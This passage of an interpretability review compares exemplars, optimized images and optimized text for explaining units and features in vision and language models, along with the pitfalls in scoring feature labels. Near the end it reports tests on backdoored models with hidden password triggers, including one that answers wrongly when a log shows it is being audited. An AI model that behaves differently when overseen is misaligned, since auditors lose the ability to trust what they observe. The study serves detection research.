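Experiments on this scale are expensive. The team estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how alike two pictures look to people. It compares each of the two test photographs, $q^+$ (strongly activating) and $q^-$ (weakly activating), with the sets of strongly and weakly activating references, $E^+$ and $E^-$. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between a test photograph and a set, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

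$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the researchers fitted to a few human results. Suppose the strong photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the weak photograph has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The sum in brackets is then 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.4. Because it is positive, the program is more likely to be right than wrong. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such pairs.

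The scores matched the human results closely. The correlation was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units, where the researchers estimated that noise in the human data would limit it to about 0.82. They then used the program to choose the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, and tested them on 236 new participants. As the program predicted, people did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low ones.

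They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. But such rankings depend on the measure. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces several other automatic measures, such as how clear a unit's example images look and how many different things they show, and reports that small, less accurate convolutional networks (the family that includes InceptionV1) usually score lower on them.

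The similarity program only matches pictures that look alike, without any information about what a unit detects, yet it predicts almost perfectly which units people find easy. People may therefore be solving the first task largely by matching too. That would favor photographs over optimized images, because a photograph is easier to match with another photograph than with an optimized image. This is an inference, because the correlation doesn't show how people make their choices.

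In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a second shortcut. Participants also see weakly activating references, so they can get the right answer by elimination. If one of the two test photographs resembles the weak references, the other must be correct, and the participant doesn't need to know what activates the unit. To measure this effect, the researchers kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000.

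Accuracy should then have been close to 50%, but it was 60.0% for units of ResNet-50 and 53.6% for units of a vision transformer. Because these baselines differ, raw scores are not comparable between networks. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer was 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline.

Elimination can't fully explain why photographs did better than optimized images. In the 2020 experiment, photographs also did better when participants saw only strongly activating references, with no examples of what the unit ignores. Still, some of the accuracy in these studies, perhaps as much as ten points, came from knowing what a unit ignores.

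Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought a feature was active. In the other, they described the feature in words. The features were extracted from six vision transformers using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs and 71 for DINOv2, a similar network trained without labels. DINOv2's score was the lowest of the six, yet participants described its features with the most confidence. An image may therefore mislead people even when it makes them feel strongly that they understand a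 feature.

This study used optimized images made with the 2023 method from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. But participants always saw the optimized image together with nine exemplars and maps of where the feature was active, so the results don't show which of these helped. The experiments that tested photographs and optimized images separately used the 2017 method or a tuned version of it. Better optimized images could narrow the gap, but they would have to overcome the advantage that photographs have in any task about photographs.

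### Comparing activations layer by layer

When an optimized image fails in experiments with people, the results can't show whether people misread it or whether it poorly represents what the network does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested the second possibility without participants. They reasoned that if an optimized image of a cat explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same parts of the network as photographs of cats do.

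They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one known category, so there is no doubt about what it is meant to detect. They chose ten categories at random and made ten optimized images for each. Then they went through the network's 138 layers and sublayers and measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pairs:

1. two photographs from the same category, such as two cats
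2. two photographs from different categories, such as a cat and a pizza
3. a photograph and an optimized image for the same category

Similarity here is a rank correlation. It is 1 if two images put a layer's activations in the same order from weakest to strongest, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The researchers rescaled the results in each layer so that the first kind of pair scored 1 and the second scored 0. For example, if two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, a cat and a pizza 0.2, and a cat photograph and an optimized cat 0.23, the rescaled score of the optimized image is

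$$\frac{0.23-0.2}{0.5-0.2}=0.1$$

In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the score for optimized images was close to 0. A photograph of a cat was about as similar to an optimized cat as it was to a photograph of a flower or an airplane. The score rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images take a largely different path through the network and so don't explain how it processes natural images. They suggest this may be why people do better with exemplars.

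The numbers clearly show that optimized images are unusual inputs, but they are weaker evidence that these images take different paths through the network than photographs do. The correlation includes all the activations in a layer, and only some of them affect the cat unit. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, of which 50 matter to that unit. If the photograph and the optimized image agree perfectly on those 50 and are unrelated on the other 950, the correlation across the layer will be only about 0.05, even though the cat unit receives the same signal from both. A stricter test would compare only the activations that contribute to the unit, or weight each one by its contribution.

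The comparison also covers only units in the last layer, while most of the experiments with people were about units in the middle of networks. It can't show that exemplars are better explanations either, because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, exemplars are natural images and would pass the test automatically. Nine photographs of faces would pass it even if the unit detected only eyes.

Defenders of optimized images can reply that an unusual input may still show what a unit computes. Physiologists used gratings, which look nothing like a forest, to measure the mechanisms that later helped predict an LGN cell's responses to films. The black curves that Cammarata and colleagues drew on plain backgrounds would probably have scored badly in the layer comparison too, because they lack the colours and textures that activate most early units, but they identified each detector's preferred curve.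 The argument is stronger for a network than for a brain, because a network doesn't adapt, so a unit's response to a strange image is a correct measurement of the function it computes.

How well an optimized image explains a unit's responses to photographs depends on whether photographs engage the same part of the unit's function. Imagine a unit that adds two signals. The first measures fur and ranges from 0 to 10 in photographs. The second measures a fine checkerboard pattern and counts only above 10, a level it never exceeds in photographs. A search can raise the checkerboard signal to 100, so the optimized image will show a checkerboard. The unit does respond to checkerboards, but this does not explain its response to any photograph, which depends entirely on fur. A researcher could discover this by looking at exemplars, or by removing the checkerboard signal and finding that the responses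 to photographs stay the same.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore what a unit might do, but not to confirm it, and always together with other evidence such as exemplars. They also advise caution when someone else supplies the network, because a person with access to it can change it so that its optimized images show unrelated pictures while its accuracy on photographs barely changes.

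### What the strongest input reveals about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also ask when optimized images are guaranteed to be reliable. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that assigns every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the optimization works perfectly and that a user learns from it which images have the lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are.

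$$\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\,x_{\max},\,f_{\min},\,f_{\max})$$

The user then applies some rule $D$, which can be anything, to turn this information into a prediction $D_f(x)$ for every other image $x$. One rule is to ignore the images and always predict the value halfway between the lowest and highest activations, so the error is never more than half the difference between them.

The first theorem states that no rule is guaranteed to do better. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$ in certain classes, the same class contains another function $f'$ with the same lowest and highest images and activations, for which

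$$\max_x\,\big|f'(x)-D_{f'}(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The classes include all functions, all neural networks, functions made of flat or sloping linear pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall. A second theorem shows, under similar assumptions, that the user can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

The proof compares two units whose input is a single brightness between 0 and 1. Both have their lowest activation, 0, at brightness 0 and their highest, 1, at brightness 1. The first unit stays at 0 until brightness 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The second climbs immediately, reaches 1 at brightness 0.5 and stays there. Any rule based only on the lowest and highest points makes the same prediction for both units. At brightness 0.5, one unit gives 0 and the other gives 1, so the prediction must be wrong by at least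 0.5 for one of them.

Knowing that a unit is linear doesn't always help. Take two units that each see two pixels with brightnesses $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1:

$$f_1=0.1+0.9x_1-0.1x_2,\qquad f_2=0.9+0.1x_1-0.9x_2$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ both have their lowest value, 0, when only the second pixel is bright, and their highest value, 1, when only the first is. When both pixels are bright, $f_1$ is 0.9 and $f_2$ is 0.1. Optimized images are sure to determine the whole function only if it is constant or a straight line in one variable, and even a small image has thousands of variables.

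The result for linear units depends on how the search limits the image. Here each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, so the search pushes both pixels to an extreme even if one hardly affects the unit. If the search instead penalizes the sum of the squared brightnesses, the best image for a linear unit is proportional to its weights, as in the earlier example with three strips. Geirhos and colleagues say that this kind of penalty could make the prediction reliable.

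The theorems also concern the worst case, meaning the largest error over all possible images, including ones that would never occur. They don't establish how large the error is for a typical photograph. One of the classes consists of networks that are optimal for some set of training data, but the $f'$ that defeats the user's rule may be optimal for a different set from the one her network was trained on. Training on ImageNet might rarely produce such a function, and Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem. The theorems are consistent with the participants' score of 82%, because people can interpret many real units correctly without any guarantee that they will do so for the next one.

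The theorems don't favour exemplars either. Two functions can agree on their five or ten highest points and still behave differently nearby, so a researcher who looks only at the top photographs has the same problem. Photographs from every level of activation give information about the intermediate values, as they did for the curve detectors, but they can't cover every possible image.

If the theory is right, units that compute simpler functions should be easier for people to understand from optimized images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they had human scores. Starting from photographs that activated each unit strongly, they ran the usual optimization and measured how sharply its direction turned from one step to the next. For a linear unit, the direction wouldn't turn at all. Units whose direction turned less in the first few steps tended to have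 higher human scores, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and score. The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and they call the evidence preliminary.

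## Exemplars, constructed prompts and optimized text in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To find out what one of its units responds to, researchers can collect real passages that activate it, write prompts that vary one factor, or have a program search for text that activates it strongly. They mostly collect passages, partly because the usual way of making feature visualizations doesn't work directly on text. That method changes an image in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but there are no tokens partway between "dog" and "wolf" for it to step through.

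The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program can adjust those numbers gradually to activate a unit. But the result usually falls between tokens. Suppose the embedding is a single number, a unit responds only to values between 2 and 4, and the nearest tokens are at 1 and 5. The search will settle on a value between 2 and 4, but neither token will activate the unit. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, note that moving to the nearest real token can lose much of the activation.

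Exemplars also take less computing time to find than optimized text. One pass through a large collection of text finds the top passages for thousands of units at once, while optimizing text requires a separate search for each unit. Thompson and colleagues' method took about 200 seconds per run, so one graphics processor would need about 230 days for 100,000 units.

Many researchers now study features instead of single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They extract the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few dozen active features at a time. Colin's group used the same kind of network on vision transformers. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most and briefly describes what they have in common.

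### How top passages depend on the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how much such descriptions depend on which collection of text is used. BERT is an early language model that can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

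Among questions from Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In a dataset built from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described a character taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who looked at only one source would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron does.

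Two people then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 top sets for neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Both judges also found patterns in 27 of the 33 top sets for randomly chosen combinations of neurons. A clear pattern among the top ten is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents something in particular, since arbitrary combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often.

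Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. BERT produces similar activations for similar sentences, so the sentences at the extreme of any direction tend to resemble each other. Sentences from each source also occupy their own region of activation space, so the extreme sentences from Quora and from novels are of different kinds. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One judge found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

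Some of the relationships they found between BERT's neurons and words did hold across sources. They sorted each source's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single source, it did so for 23–30% of the pairs of neuron and word. It did so in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, though by chance this would happen less than once in ten million. Most of the regularities in one source therefore do not hold in at least one other.

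### Writing labels and testing them

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both labelling neurons and testing the labels. They had GPT-4 read passages that activated a GPT-2 neuron and write a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token in a set of passages. Each explanation's score, now called a simulation score, is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

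OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring labels describe correlations and could fail badly on unusual text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same labels and found high error rates even among those GPT-4 was most confident about. Changing the neurons also had little or none of the effect on the model that the labels implied.

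Researchers usually calculated simulation scores on a mixture of random passages and the passages that activated the unit most. This gave an advantage to labels based on the top passages, much as photographs had an advantage in the first experiments with human observers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) tested labels on 100 passages that activated a feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't. The two main scores were detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads the label and decides whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether the label fits them. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both.

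They also found that, across more than 500 features, labels based on the whole range of activation did better on average than labels based only on top passages. The labels from top passages were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed many of the weaker activations.

| Passages used to write the label | Label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top only | Buffers that separate or protect things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
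| Whole range | Buffers and zones, but also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Top only | Food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Whole range | Words near prepositions and articles | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The first feature seems to respond partly to a string of letters, and its strongest passages happen to be about a concept whose name contains those letters. The second has a clear meaning at its strongest activations, which the weaker passages obscured. Later protocols combine the two kinds of passage or sample passages across the range of activation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses four passages from each of ten levels of activation. Transcoders learn to predict a layer's output from its input, and the paper finds that their labels stay more accurate at weak activations than those of sparse autoencoders.

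In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the median label scored about 0.75 in both tests, while randomly assigned labels scored 0.51, so labels are informative but far from complete. Some features also have no simple description in terms of the text that activates them. One makes the model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activate it have in common only that such a word is likely to come next. The researchers could describe such features better by increasing the features' activity and reading what the model wrote.

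### Near-miss passages

Random inactive passages are an easy test of a feature's label. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't", so the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. If one inactive passage in 1,000 contains "stop", then 100 random inactive passages will contain no "stop" with a probability of $0.999^{100}\approx 0.90$. In that case, the broad label matches every active passage and no inactive one, so it gets a perfect score.

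If every inactive passage instead contains "stop" after some other word, the label will match all of them and score 0.5, the same as guessing. These near-misses are like an eye without a face. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and ordinary active passages can show this because some will contain "won't stop".

Finding near-misses automatically requires guessing what resembles the feature. Paulo and colleagues suggested using passages that activate a similar feature, one with a similar effect when the autoencoder rebuilds the layer's activity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes up to 50 such passages per feature. It also bases each label on up to ten top passages and five from each quarter of the activation range, and takes the test passages from separate articles. Two language models each write labels and test the other's.

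### What a label's score measures

The way a program prepares the test passages can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features and their labels. The active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the ninth token. The rule "answer yes if the ninth token is marked" scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

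Neuronpedia hadn't saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in the inactive passages were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the models would not be statistically significant. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of position, also scored 0.969. The models may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely followed the central mark in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a score of 0.838 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

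So that the position of the peak gave no clue, Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random points and had a commercial model predict the activations of 49 features. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. With an open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The labels therefore contain information about when features fire, but a correlation of 0.331 explains only about 11% of the variance. Like Colin's group in the image tests, Chen recommends comparing every score with the score a method can achieve without the explanation.

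Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly labelled and scored features of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of score variation that comes from consistent differences between features. Reliability is 1 if one feature always scores 0.9 and another always scores 0.5, and close to 0 if their scores vary at random around the same average.

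| What changed | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Source of the text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random choice of passages from one source | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Average detection scores hid this instability, ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four sources of text for Pythia-160M. But when the researchers drew a new sample from the same source, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten only about as much as expected by chance. Reliability was also poor between two collections of general web text, so specialized features can't be the only explanation. An effect like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT therefore also occurs in a newer model, even within a single source.

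Small samples may explain part of it. Each source contributed 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues used ten million. A feature that fires 200 times in ten million tokens would fire only about six times in 320,000, and a label based on so few passages is likely to change with the sample. In one large autoencoder, about 30% of the features were at least this rare.

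Fuzzing was the least reliable score overall, although Paulo and colleagues had found that it agreed best with human ratings. Both results can hold, because a score can agree with people on one set of passages and still change when the passages change. Vague wording seems to be a smaller problem. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free-form descriptions with a structured notation that was as accurate, more concise and more consistent.

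### Constructed prompts

Passages from a dataset rarely include every combination needed to distinguish two labels. A researcher can write the missing ones, as a physiologist designs gratings. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one respect, and a template is a fixed text with a slot for the part that varies. To test the "stop" feature, she could use "Please don't stop the car", "Please do stop the car" and "Please don't start the car". If only the first activates the feature, both the word and its context matter.

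This approach requires a hypothesis, but a language model can supply one. OpenAI found that labels scored higher when GPT-4 invented possible counterexamples and revised the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had a program propose competing labels and test them with prompts designed to tell them apart. In their tests, mainly on Google's Gemma 2 models, this gave better labels than a single attempt.

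*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) shows how such prompts can mislead. It uses 500 story templates, each with a fixed beginning, one sentence that a program can rewrite, and a fixed ending that stops just before a chosen word. In one story, Max tries a new hiking trail, checks the forecast and packs extra water, and when he reaches the summit he is either "triumphant" or "injured". The original sentence makes "triumphant" the natural choice, and the program has to rewrite that sentence so that the model favours "injured".

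They measured success with logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. If one word's logit is higher than another's by $d$, that word is $e^d$ times as probable. Suppose the logit for "triumphant" starts 2 higher than the logit for "injured", which makes "triumphant" about 7.4 times as probable. If the new sentence makes the logit for "injured" 1 higher instead, "injured" becomes about 2.7 times as probable as "triumphant".

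In the hiking story, the program had Max check the weather carefully "yet" choose unsuitable gear, which is the kind of solution the researchers expected. It often reversed a sentence's meaning by adding a conjunction like this. In another story, a politician works with researchers on a healthcare plan, and economists find the plan either "sound" or "rash". The program replaced the sentence about research with a nearly meaningless one that mentioned shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely, but in its medical sense.

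A researcher who looked only at the logits couldn't tell the two solutions apart and could conclude that the new sentence had made the plan seem hasty. The template's single target word, "rash", has two meanings, and the test couldn't distinguish between them. Repeating it with "reckless" would probably have exposed the problem.

The program can also rewrite a whole sentence, changing several things at once, so the result doesn't show whether Max's gear or the word "yet" mattered more. A strict minimal pair would change only "suitable" to "unsuitable". The names, settings and endings never vary within a story, so the study can't show how much they contribute. It measured only the model's predictions, not the activation of any unit. The templates therefore show which changes are enough to alter a prediction, but not which features are responsible.

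Thompson and colleagues used something closer to minimal pairs to study single neurons. For each position in a prompt, they tried 32 alternative tokens and measured how much each swap raised or lowered the neuron's activation. A neuron in the second layer depended on the last few tokens, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also responded to earlier context. The swaps show which tokens matter in one prompt but not which other prompts would activate the neuron.

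### Searching for fluent text

The same researchers developed a search that works directly on tokens, called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It looks for a prompt $\mathbf{t}$ that maximizes

$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{t}) = f(\mathbf{t}) - \lambda H(\mathbf{t})$$

where $f$ is the unit's activation and $H$ measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model. $H$ is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. In 12-token stretches of ordinary text, $H$ averages 3.7, the value it would have if every token had a probability of about 1 in 40. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts, like the penalty that keeps optimized images close to photographs.

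Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts of 12 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{56}$ of them, so the program relies on derivatives to choose which to try:

1. It starts with eight random prompts and eight values of $\lambda$.
2. For each position in each prompt, it uses derivatives to list the 512 replacement tokens that seem most likely to increase $L_\lambda$.
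3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with a token from the list.
4. It runs all 256 variants through the model and keeps the best one for each $\lambda$.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds it keeps only one prompt and rebuilds the others from it, which helps it escape dead ends.

Step 4 is necessary because a derivative predicts the effect of a small change, and replacing a token is a large one. The eight values of $\lambda$ produce results that range from fluent to strange. For one neuron of Pythia-12B, an open language model, the search found a readable prompt ending in "so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and an $H$ of 3.48. It also found a jumble of symbols ending in "example", with an activation of 10.16 and an $H$ of 8.16. The jumble scores higher when $\lambda$ is 0.1 (9.34 to 6.99), and the readable prompt scores higher when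 $\lambda$ is 1 (3.86 to 2.00).

The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search found that it also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "i.e. for example", which would be very rare in a dataset, activate it more strongly than either phrase alone. But prompts unrelated to examples could also produce activations of up to 5, so the optimized text shows only what activates the neuron most strongly. For another neuron, the strongest prompts had no obvious theme. The search was also unreliable, with the highest activation varying from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs on the "example" neuron.

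### Optimized text and the best dataset passages

Whether optimized text activates units more than real passages do depends on how fluent it has to be. For the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues compared optimized prompts with the top 64 passages from 500 million tokens. At an $H$ of 4, close to that of ordinary text, the optimized prompts gave activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. The researchers also tested 50 random combinations of activations at each of seven layers, this time against the best passages from 100 million tokens. The optimized prompts gave higher activations when $H$ was unlimited, but the passages gave slightly higher ones when $H$ had to be below 6.

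Graham and colleagues later tested several ways of generating text that strongly activates a feature, using 205 autoencoder features from Gemma 2 and Llama models. They compared each method's most activating text with the most activating passages on Neuronpedia, counting only text with an $H$ between 3 and 9.

| Method | Features for which it beat the best dataset passage |
|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% |
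| EPO, with GPT-4o proposing new versions | 94.9% |
| EPO, with another model rewriting the less important tokens | 96.9% |
| The same kind of search without a fluency penalty | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the label and top passages | 17.3% |

These results seem much more favourable to optimized text than the earlier ones with random combinations, perhaps partly because of the limit on fluency. For 12-token stretches of ordinary text, the standard deviation of $H$ is 1.1, so a value of 9 is almost five standard deviations above the average. The two studies used different models and prompt lengths, so their values of $H$ are not strictly comparable. Features also differ from random combinations. A larger collection of passages would narrow the gap between the top passages and optimized text. Still, the table shows that the top passages on Neuronpedia are usually far from a feature's maximum.

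Optimized text also corrected some labels. The top passages for one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the search found stronger responses to famous people from the past. Another feature's label was misleading because the feature responds mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o relied on the label and failed to activate the feature, while EPO, which didn't use the label, succeeded.

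The researchers also tested the search on models where the answer was known, because they or others had trained the models to behave differently when the prompt contained a hidden trigger, such as a password. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a password of two or three tokens. A partial password has no effect on the model's output, so the search gets no signal until every token is in place, much as a very selective neuron almost never fires to white noise.

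Another model gave wrong answers whenever a system log indicated that it was being audited. Searching for text that produced wrong answers never recovered this trigger. When the researchers instead trained a simple detector for the trigger on the model's internal activity and optimized text to activate the detector, the text produced wrong answers almost every time. But they needed examples of the trigger to train the detector, and a researcher looking for an unknown trigger would not have them.

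### Agreement between methods and missing comparisons

The methods agree best on units whose strongest activations share a clear theme. Thompson and colleagues note that dataset passages would have revealed much of what the search found about the "example" neuron, though not the unusual combinations. Real passages and optimized text both show that a unit's strongest activations can misrepresent its weaker ones, as with the "buffer" feature and the "example" neuron. When the methods disagree, as with the celebrities, the top passages usually suggest a narrower feature than the optimized text does.

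None of these studies compares all three kinds of evidence on the same units. Graham and colleagues suggest that optimized text could lead to more precise labels, but they give examples, not scores for such labels on new passages. A direct test would be to write one label from exemplars, one from constructed prompts and one from optimized text, then score all three on ordinary passages, near-misses and unusual text. These studies also don't repeat for text the experiments in which people predicted a unit's response after seeing real or optimized images, or check whether optimized text activates the same parts of a model as ordinary text. The tests of optimized text used models with at most 12 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the search would work on the largest current models.
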